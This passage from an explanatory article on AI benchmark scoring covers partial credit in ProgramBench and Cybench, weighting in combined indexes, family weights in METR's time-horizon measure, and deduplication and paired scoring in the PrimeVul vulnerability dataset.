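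One bad test also affects the score far more under the strict rule. In a program with 770 tests, a test that no model could reasonably pass lowers partial credit by only 0.13 points, but it makes the whole program impossible to complete. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some tests do check behavior that a model has no reasonable way to discover, and gives the example of seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 programs and found no tests that used options or commands missing from the documentation. They also point out that the model can run the original program and observe any tested behavior by trying the same input. However, the model still has to think of that input.

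SWE-bench is just as strict, since a solution must pass every relevant test. OpenAI explains that each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else.

Partial credit would work badly here. Suppose a problem has five tests in the first set and 95 in the second. An agent that changes nothing would pass 95% of them, while one that fixes the bug but makes ten tests in the second set fail would pass only 90%. Neither has produced a change a developer would want to accept. Scoring only the first set would give no credit for doing nothing, but it would ignore damage to the rest of the software.

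The case for the strict rule is weaker when the task is to write a whole program. Someone who uses only a few features of a video converter might be happy with a version that fails 1% of its tests if the failures are in other features, while another user might find it useless because it corrupted one file. The strict score comes closer to measuring whether anyone could rely on the program, but neither score accounts for which failures matter to a particular user. Even a program that passes every test may differ from the original, because the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines of code in a sample of 100 programs, and ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use.

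### Cybench: partial credit and guidance

In a "capture the flag" security challenge, a team tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret text, the flag. The natural score is for the whole task, because the team either gets the flag or doesn't. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 such challenges from four professional-level competitions and divided each into subtasks. Each subtask is a question about one step of the solution, and the answer to the last one is always the flag.

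Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. In the unguided runs, the agent got only the challenge. In the guided runs, it got the subtask questions one after another. These runs produce three scores:

- The unguided score is the share of challenges in which the agent found the flag without help.
- The guided score is the share in which it found the flag after going through the earlier questions.
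- The subtask score is the share of questions answered correctly in each challenge, averaged over challenges. This is a per-family average with the challenge as the family.

The table shows the results with one attempt per challenge.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 15.0% (6) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% (5) | 17.5% (7) | 28.7% |
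| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% (4) | 12.5% (5) | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% (4) | 10.0% (4) | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% (3) | 15.0% (6) | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70b Chat | 5.0% (2) | 7.5% (3) | 8.2% |
| Average of the eight | 9.7% | 10.9% | 26.5% |

Each score has a different leader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without guidance, GPT-4o solved the most with guidance, and o1-preview answered the largest share of subtask questions. But the same four models have the four highest unguided scores and the four highest subtask scores. With 40 challenges, one more success adds 2.5 percentage points, so most of the gaps in the first two columns come from one or two challenges.

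In this experiment, nearly all of the rise from 9.7% to 26.5% came from the change of unit. A small part came from the subtask questions themselves, which tell the agent what to look for and so change the task as well as the scoring. The guided score separates the two effects. Moving from the first column to the second gives the agent the questions but still counts only flags, which adds 1.2 points on average. Moving from the second to the third keeps the same runs but gives credit for each question, which adds 15.5 points.

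Three models also scored lower with guidance, but that may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues retested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four different agent designs, counting the best of three attempts. The guided score was not lower than the unguided score in any of these eight combinations. The average score was 15.9% unguided and 20.0% guided, and the average subtask score was 44.2%. Guidance therefore added about 4 percentage points, and partial credit added another 24.

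An unguided agent could take up to 15 steps per challenge, while a guided agent could take up to five per question, or 25 on a challenge with five questions. The difference in step limits could account for some of the effect of guidance.

Guidance also complicates comparisons with people. No model working without it solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes when it was given guidance. The human teams didn't have the guiding questions, so this is not evidence that GPT-4o could do 52 minutes of expert work alone.

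The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as a solved task: ProgramBench requires every part to be correct, while Cybench requires only the final result. On one Cybench challenge with five questions, GPT-4o got the second one wrong and the other four right, including the flag. Its guided score was 100% and its subtask score was 80%. Partial credit can therefore lower the score for a solved challenge, which can't happen under ProgramBench's rule.

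Cybench's unguided score best indicates what an agent can do without a human expert. The subtask score can show improvement earlier, and it may be more relevant when an expert works with the agent and can take over the steps it fails. But the subtask score depends on how the questions divide the work, because an easy opening question, such as which file contains a flaw, earns the same credit as the hardest step in the same challenge.

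These scores are out of date, because all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Cybench is also not one of the four cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym).

### Splitting a benchmark in two

The same problem affects indexes that combine several benchmarks. Suppose an index is the plain average of a coding, a mathematics and a vision benchmark. Model G scores 90%, 60% and 60%, and Model H scores 66%, 75% and 75%, so Model H leads by 72 to 70. If someone divides the coding benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and the index counts each half as a separate benchmark, Model G leads by 75 to 70.5, even though neither model's answers have changed.

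Indexes with more elaborate formulas can have the same weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method, which Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates one capability number for each model, even if the models took different tests. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

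$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

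Each pair of a model and a benchmark adds one squared difference to that sum, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 16,000. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar ones, each model that took it adds two nearly identical squared differences. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially doubles the benchmark's weight, although the models' answers haven't changed.

The models in Ho and colleagues' data average about seven benchmark scores each. For a model with exactly seven, splitting one benchmark in two raises its share of that model's squared differences from 1 in 7 (14%) to 2 in 8 (25%). A split could also add models to the index, because they leave out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A model with three scores would qualify if one of them became two.

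The extra weight has little effect on a model whose score on the benchmark is close to what its other results predict, but it matters more for specialized models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Splitting SWE-bench Verified would tend to raise the Claude models' capability estimates, and splitting GeoBench would tend to lower them.

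Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They suggest using question-level results in future, which would make the index independent of how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. But if every question had equal weight, the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, would count 32 times as much as the 500 instances of SWE-bench Verified. Avoiding that would again require deciding how much each benchmark should count.

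## METR's time horizon: weighting families of similar tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, is best known for its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Many of METR's tasks are versions of one another, so it has to decide how much each family of tasks should count. It compromises between weighting every task equally and weighting every family equally. This choice has changed the results much less than the choice of which tasks to include.

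### From human times to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three suites. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 longer tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, taking one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, each eight hours long.

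For most tasks, METR times skilled people and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody succeeds, it estimates the length. An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which has an S shape, to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

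Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model.

METR's July 2025 note *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives 0.6 as a typical value of $\beta$. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

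The measure also depends on what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide among themselves. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

The number of attempts doesn't affect a task's weight, because the fit uses the share of attempts that succeed. Extra attempts also add little information, because a model usually gets the same result each time it tries a task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 26 models and found that 83% of model-task pairs had the same result on every attempt. The share would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

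### How much a family counts

A family might contain a 3×3 crossword, a 5×5 crossword and other variants of the same puzzle. METR's suite 1.1, which it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks. Each task in a family of $n$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the fit finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{t} w_t\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big], \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

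where $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, $p_t$ is the chance that the curve predicts, and $n_t$ is the size of the task's family. The bracket is largest when the prediction matches the result.

A hypothetical test of 20 one-hour tasks shows how much the rule could matter. Sixteen of the tasks belong to one family, and a model always solves them. The other four are unrelated to the family or to each other, and the model always fails them. The last column assumes the typical slope of 0.6.

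| Rule | Weight of each task in the large family | Weight of the whole family | Success rate at one hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks equal | 1 | 16 | 80% | 5 hours |
| METR's rule | 1/4 | 4 | 50% | 1 hour |
| Families equal | 1/16 | 1 | 20% | 12 minutes |

Weighting every task equally would count sixteen crosswords as sixteen separate pieces of evidence. If families were weighted equally instead, all sixteen together would have no more influence than one unrelated task, although they do provide some extra information. Giving a family of $n$ tasks a total weight of $\sqrt{n}$ falls between the two, but no theory requires that choice, and Nguyen and Fithian call it a heuristic. The total weight equals the family's effective sample size only if the correlation between its results is $1/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, which is a third for a family of four and a fifth for a family of sixteen.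 No single correlation therefore justifies the rule for every family.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the square-root rule to SWE-bench Verified, with each repository as a family. Django has 46% of the weight when instances are weighted equally, 24% under the square-root rule, and 8% when repositories are weighted equally. An average with the square-root weights would be about as precise as a plain average over 343 instances, compared with 73 when repositories are weighted equally. The rule therefore roughly halves Django's weight without letting Flask's one instance dominate.

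The result still depends on how METR groups tasks into families. If it split a family of sixteen tasks into four families of four, the tasks' combined weight would rise from 4 to 8.

### Why the bootstrap starts with families

METR calculates its margins of error with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 samples. For each sample, the bootstrap draws families first, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and METR recalculates the weights.

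The three levels reflect three ways the results could have differed by chance. A model might have done better on another attempt, METR might have written other variants of a task, or it might have thought of other kinds of task. Redrawing only attempts would cover the first. Redrawing individual tasks would still treat the crosswords as independent, and some of them would appear in nearly every sample. Drawing whole families leaves all the crosswords out of more than a third of the samples. However, the method can't account for kinds of task that METR never wrote.

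Much of this error is common to all models. If the two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy, every model's horizon goes up. Comparisons between models are therefore more precise than their separate intervals suggest, and Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth trend than in any one model's horizon. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

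### The effect of the weights

In a March 2026 analysis of its own modeling choices, METR found that dropping the family weights changed the horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues had also tried giving every task or every family equal weight, and reported that their results were largely robust to such changes.

The July 2025 note suggests a somewhat larger effect. It uses a simpler method that needs only a model's overall success rate, so that METR could estimate horizons from other organizations' benchmarks. On METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons that were usually within 25% of the standard ones and always within a factor of two. METR thinks the family weights explain most of the difference. But the simpler method also assumes the same slope for every model, so the March test better isolates the effect of the weights.

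The sizes of the families help explain why the effect is small. The table shows the estimated distribution of weight across the original 170 tasks, assuming that families within a suite are equally large and each RE-Bench task is its own family. The last row combines Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates of 100% on SWAA, 58% on HCAST and 4% on RE-Bench.

| | Tasks equal | METR's rule | Families equal |
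|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (66 tasks, 5 families) | 39% | 20% | 9% |
| HCAST (97 tasks, 46 families) | 57% | 73% | 79% |
| RE-Bench (7 tasks) | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate | 72% | 62% | 55% |

The average success rate changes by 17 points between the first and last columns. The horizon is much less sensitive because the curve takes task length into account. Most of the weight that moves comes from SWAA, whose tasks last seconds, and the curve already predicts that a model with a one-hour horizon will solve nearly all of them. METR found that leaving out SWAA also changed the horizons by less than 10%.

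A change of that size could reverse the order of two models only if they were nearly tied. On suite 1.1, for example, METR first estimated time horizons of 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the weights affect the choice between statistical models. They measured prediction error in four ways under each of three weightings (equal tasks, equal families and METR's rule), for 12 measures in total. Two models of their own, which allow difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, had lower error on all 12 than a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every AI. That version beat METR's original curve on 11 of the 12. The exception was a measure that weighted tasks equally, so the unit affected only one of these comparisons.

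### Leaving out the public tasks

Other choices matter more than the weights. METR's March analysis gives these effects on the 50% horizon:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Drop the family weights | Less than 10% |
| Leave out SWAA | Less than 10% |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct an error in the fitting method | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
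| Leave out public tasks | Generally within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The last change removes results instead of reweighting them. METR has published the descriptions and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five that remain from RE-Bench. Without these tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Four RE-Bench tasks account for the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts at them. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one and all of its attempts at the other three. Each task is eight hours long, and METR has few others of that length. Each also appears, from its name, to be its own family, which would give it four times the weight of a task in a family of sixteen.

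METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks all involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. The model could also have seen the tasks in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. If skill at optimization raised the scores on four of the tasks together, those tasks behave much like a family. Grouping all five RE-Bench tasks would reduce their total weight from 5 to 2.2. The bootstrap would also include or omit them together, which would probably widen the interval.

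The interval for Opus 4.6 is already wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, and includes both estimates (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon is similar without the public tasks, removing them shrinks Opus 4.6's lead from a factor of 2.4 to 1.4.

Removing METR's public tasks may not remove every task with a solution online. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 64 tasks with public solutions, about 34% of all HCAST tasks. In its comparison, METR removes 28, or 18% of the HCAST tasks in suite 1.1. Some of the difference may come from tasks that METR doesn't use, but if any of the remaining tasks have solutions online, the private-only estimate could still be too high.

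### A larger suite and a faster trend

For suite 1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Under METR's rule, a new task adds less weight the larger its family already is. A sixteenth crossword would raise the crossword family's weight by 0.13, while a task that starts a new family adds 1.

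METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on suite 1.1, including these seven:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

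The seven models rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original suite and 59 times on suite 1.1. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

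METR also switched to different testing software. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the horizons were almost the same, so it attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Few tasks in the range that matters

A set of 170 tasks can still include few of any particular length. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and only 14 of the original tasks were in that range. Since descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, a company could train its models on similar tasks and raise their horizons, even unintentionally.

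If a model's horizon depended only on these 14 tasks, with equal weights and the typical slope, solving eight instead of seven would lengthen it by about 40%, and solving nine would almost double it. The actual effect is smaller because the curve uses tasks of every length.

Using tasks of every length has its own disadvantages. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. It solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity challenges. Failures on very short tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

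The post also suggests that the logistic curve itself may produce the exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' average scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Small gains in score therefore become large gains in the horizon. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, although their scores were 75% and 70%.

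The criticism of thin coverage has more support within METR. In January 2026, Kwa wrote for METR that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, and that he didn't know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Measuring the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

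### The top of the range in 2026

The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR has timed successful human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the rest. By its analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

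METR's *February 2026 progress report* described suite 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's estimated time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30, so the upper part of the interval is an extrapolation. Changing the family weights can't make up for the lack of longer tasks.

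METR published its next update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Horizons that include such tasks aren't directly comparable with those from suite 1.1, because changing the tasks can substantially change a model's horizon, as it did for GPT-5 in January.

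## PrimeVul: removing duplicate code and scoring in pairs

METR gives related tasks less weight. Benchmark creators can also delete duplicates, or group similar items and count each group as one success only if a model gets every item right. PrimeVul, a 2024 test of whether AI models can recognize security flaws in code, uses both methods. One model's score fell from 68% on an older dataset to 3% on PrimeVul, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so duplicates may explain only a small part of the drop.

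### How copies get into a test

In this kind of test, a model reads one function (a block of code that does a particular job) and labels it flawed or safe. Most datasets start from commits (saved changes to a project's code) that fixed a known flaw. Their creators label the old version of every changed function as flawed, and label the new versions and any functions the commit didn't change as safe.

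Duplicates are hard to avoid with this method. One reason, according to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), is that dataset creators collect code from several versions of the same project to find as many flaws as possible. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one popular dataset, two commits for the same flaw put the same function into both the training and test data.

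Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, separates copies within a test set from copies shared between training and test data. Copies within the test set give one function several votes. If a share $d$ of the test items are surplus copies, the score is

$$s = (1-d)\,s_{distinct} + d\,s_{surplus}$$

where $s_{distinct}$ is the score with each function counted once and $s_{surplus}$ is the score on the surplus copies. Suppose a test has 100 items but only 80 distinct functions, because one function appears 21 times. A model that gets 40 of the 80 right scores 50% if each function counts once. On the full test it scores 60% if the repeated function is one of the 40, and 40% if it isn't.

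A tester can weight each of $c$ copies by $1/c$ instead of deleting the surplus. The result is a per-family average in which each set of copies is a family.

Reweighting doesn't help with copies shared between training and test data, because the model may have memorized the answer. Allamanis trained a small model to predict the next word or symbol in JavaScript code. Excluding test files that had copies in the training data lowered its accuracy from 55.1% to 49.1% overall, and from 17.7% to 8.6% on names chosen by programmers, which are harder to guess. Copies within the test set made little difference on average. Larger versions of the model gained more from the shared copies, so duplicates can also distort comparisons between models.

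Deleting copies isn't always right. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that deciphers deliberately obscured code. Such code often contains copied libraries, so a test without copies would be less realistic.

### What changed in PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues checked how many of the flawed functions in the test sets of four older datasets had an exact copy in the training data, ignoring spacing. The share was 12.7% in BigVul, 18.9% in CVEFixes, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul had already removed duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of a text. But an extra space changes the hash, so this method missed copies that differed only in spacing.

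For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged BigVul, CVEFixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, hashed the result, and kept one function per hash. They also dropped functions in which a commit had changed only the spacing.

This removes exact copies, but a function with one renamed variable still counts as new. A security fix often changes only a few lines, so a looser rule could delete the repaired version of a function as a near-copy of the flawed one, even though the correct answers for the two are opposite.

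Ding and colleagues also changed the labels. A commit that fixes a flaw often changes other functions too, and the older method labels all of them as flawed. According to an earlier study that Ding and colleagues cite, only 25% of BigVul's "flawed" functions really were. PrimeVul labels a function as flawed only in two cases:

- It is the only function that the commit changed.
- The flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function there.

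Manual checks found 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second.

Finally, Ding and colleagues split the data by date, using the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. They keep functions from the same commit in the same split. The finished dataset has 6,968 flawed and 228,800 safe functions.

Many of the remaining functions are still related, like SWE-bench issues from the same repository. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses a subset of 187 flawed functions and their repaired versions from 60 projects, and 38 of the 187 come from the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

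Duplicates also return when researchers combine datasets. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labeled as flawed in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents confirmed 20,510. Removing exact copies and resolving contradictory labels reduced these to 15,890 distinct flawed functions, 23% fewer. Some overlap is inevitable because PrimeVul includes material from the other two datasets.

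### Why the score fell from 68% to 3%

The headline number for this task is usually F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are really flawed, and recall is the share of flawed functions that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

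Here $TP$ is the number of flaws caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of flaws missed. Functions that the model correctly labels safe don't appear in the formula.

The sharp fall comes from StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
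| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |

Accuracy rose while F1 fell sharply. Only 695 of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions are flawed, so a model that labels every function safe is 97.3% accurate. The figures in the second row imply that StarCoder2 detected about 12 of the 695 flawed functions. After training on PrimeVul, it detected about 85.

Training StarCoder2 on PrimeVul recovers 15 of the 65 lost points, so part of the fall comes from training on one dataset and testing on another. Several differences between the datasets could contribute to the remaining 50.

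One difference is that PrimeVul has a lower proportion of flawed functions, which can lower F1 even when the detector is equally good. For example, a detector that catches 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe functions has an F1 of about 70% if 6% of functions are flawed, but 60% if 3% are.

Labels also affect scores. Zhang and Chen tested five detectors on BigVul with the original labels and on their corrected version of the data, without retraining the detectors. F1 was 4 to 27 points lower on the corrected data. Their corrections also removed duplicates and undecided cases, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

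The effect of exact copies in the BigVul test is easier to bound. If StarCoder2 had correctly flagged all of the 12.7% of flawed functions that have a copy in the training data, removing them would lower its F1 from 68% to between 62% and 65%. Exact copies would then account for at most about 6 of the 65 points it loses on PrimeVul. Near-copies could add to this, as could similar fixes from one commit, which a random split can scatter across training and test data.

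Ding and colleagues changed the copies, labels and dates together, so their comparison doesn't separate the effects. In a related task, *R+R* (2025) came closer to separating them. It retrained VulRepair, a model that writes fixes for flawed functions, after removing training examples that also appeared in the test set or had inconsistent labels. VulRepair's success rate fell from 40.4% to 7.1%. Duplicates may matter more for writing fixes than for detecting flaws, because a model can reproduce a memorized fix word for word. The smaller training set may also have hurt the model.

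### One success per pair

Even without duplicate code, a model can score well by recognizing what flawed functions tend to look like. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), which still uses PrimeVul as its main dataset, reports that flaws are 34 times as common among the longest functions in PrimeVul's training data as among the shortest. A model that flagged long functions would therefore do better than one that guessed.

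Ding and colleagues matched flawed functions with their repaired versions, keeping only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each function separately, and the pair counts as one success only if the model flags the flawed version and clears the repaired one. The other possible outcomes are flagging both, clearing both, and getting both wrong, which is called a reversed pair.

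A model that calls every function flawed is right about 100 of the 200 functions in 100 pairs, so it scores 50% per function. Its F1 is 67%, because it catches every flawed function and half the functions it flags are flawed. But it scores 0% per pair, because it gets one function in each pair wrong. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% per function on average, but it gets 25% of pairs right.

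Because every pair is correct, reversed or half right, the two units have a simple relation:

$$\text{functions correct} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C - R}{2}$$

where $C$ is the share of correct pairs and $R$ the share of reversed pairs.

In the original tests on 564 pairs, StarCoder2 got 13 pairs right (2.3%) after training on PrimeVul, and it called both functions safe in 88% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did best, getting 12.9% of pairs right. Random guessing got 22.7%, and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

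That conclusion depends on the unit. GPT-4 reversed the labels in only 8.3% of pairs, while random guessing reversed them in 24.7%. Per function, GPT-4 was right 52.3% of the time and random guessing 49.0%. With a margin of error of about 2 points, GPT-4 could tell the versions apart slightly better than chance. It scored below random guessing per pair because it usually gave both functions the same answer.

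Wrong labels also limit the pair score a perfect judge can get. If the function labeled "flawed" is actually safe, the judge correctly calls both versions safe and fails the pair. With 8% to 14% of labels wrong, it would score roughly 86% to 92%.

### Results for newer models

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 and 2026 on pairs from several sources. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, the models got between 7% and 18% right. The table shows the results on 1,000 pairs, many also from PrimeVul. The last row shows the model that calls everything flawed.

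| Model | F1 | Functions correct | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 55% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 81.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66.7% | 61% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1% | 56% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 58% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 51% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 55% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 44.3% |
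| Qwen3-Coder | 52.4% | 53% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 41.1% |
| Everything flawed | 66.7% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it barely beats the model that flags everything, and it ranks fifth when scored in pairs. Across all seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

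The pair score is flawed too, because random guessing can produce correct pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reverses about six times as many. A model that flags functions at random with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of pairs right and reverses the same share, so some of Qwen3-8B's correct pairs are probably luck. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also report a net score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones. By the formula above, the net score ranks models in the same order as the share of correct functions, with Opus ahead of Qwen3-8B. For 37 of the 68 models in the full study, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

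These results are weak evidence of what AI can do in security work when it has more information. Whether a function is safe can depend on code elsewhere in the program, such as an earlier check of its inputs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one system that got 64% of PrimeVul pairs right after several AI agents worked out how the code was supposed to behave. They didn't measure how well people do on the same pairs, and the seven models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

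Some published pair scores are much higher because the task is different. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, showed models the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function together. GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right, GPT-5 80.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 73.3%. When GPT-4.1 saw single functions in the same study, it was right only 59.8% of the time. A model that sees both versions can compare them and look for the added safety check. Length alone would be a strong clue, since the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs.

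A model can also get a pair right through faulty reasoning. *VulInstruct* (2025) also requires the model's explanation to match the known flaw, as judged by another AI model.

### Rewritten problems and larger families

The same idea works for problems that testers rewrite without changing what they ask. Gao and colleagues gave models short programs and asked them to predict the output. They then rewrote the programs in four ways that left the behavior unchanged:

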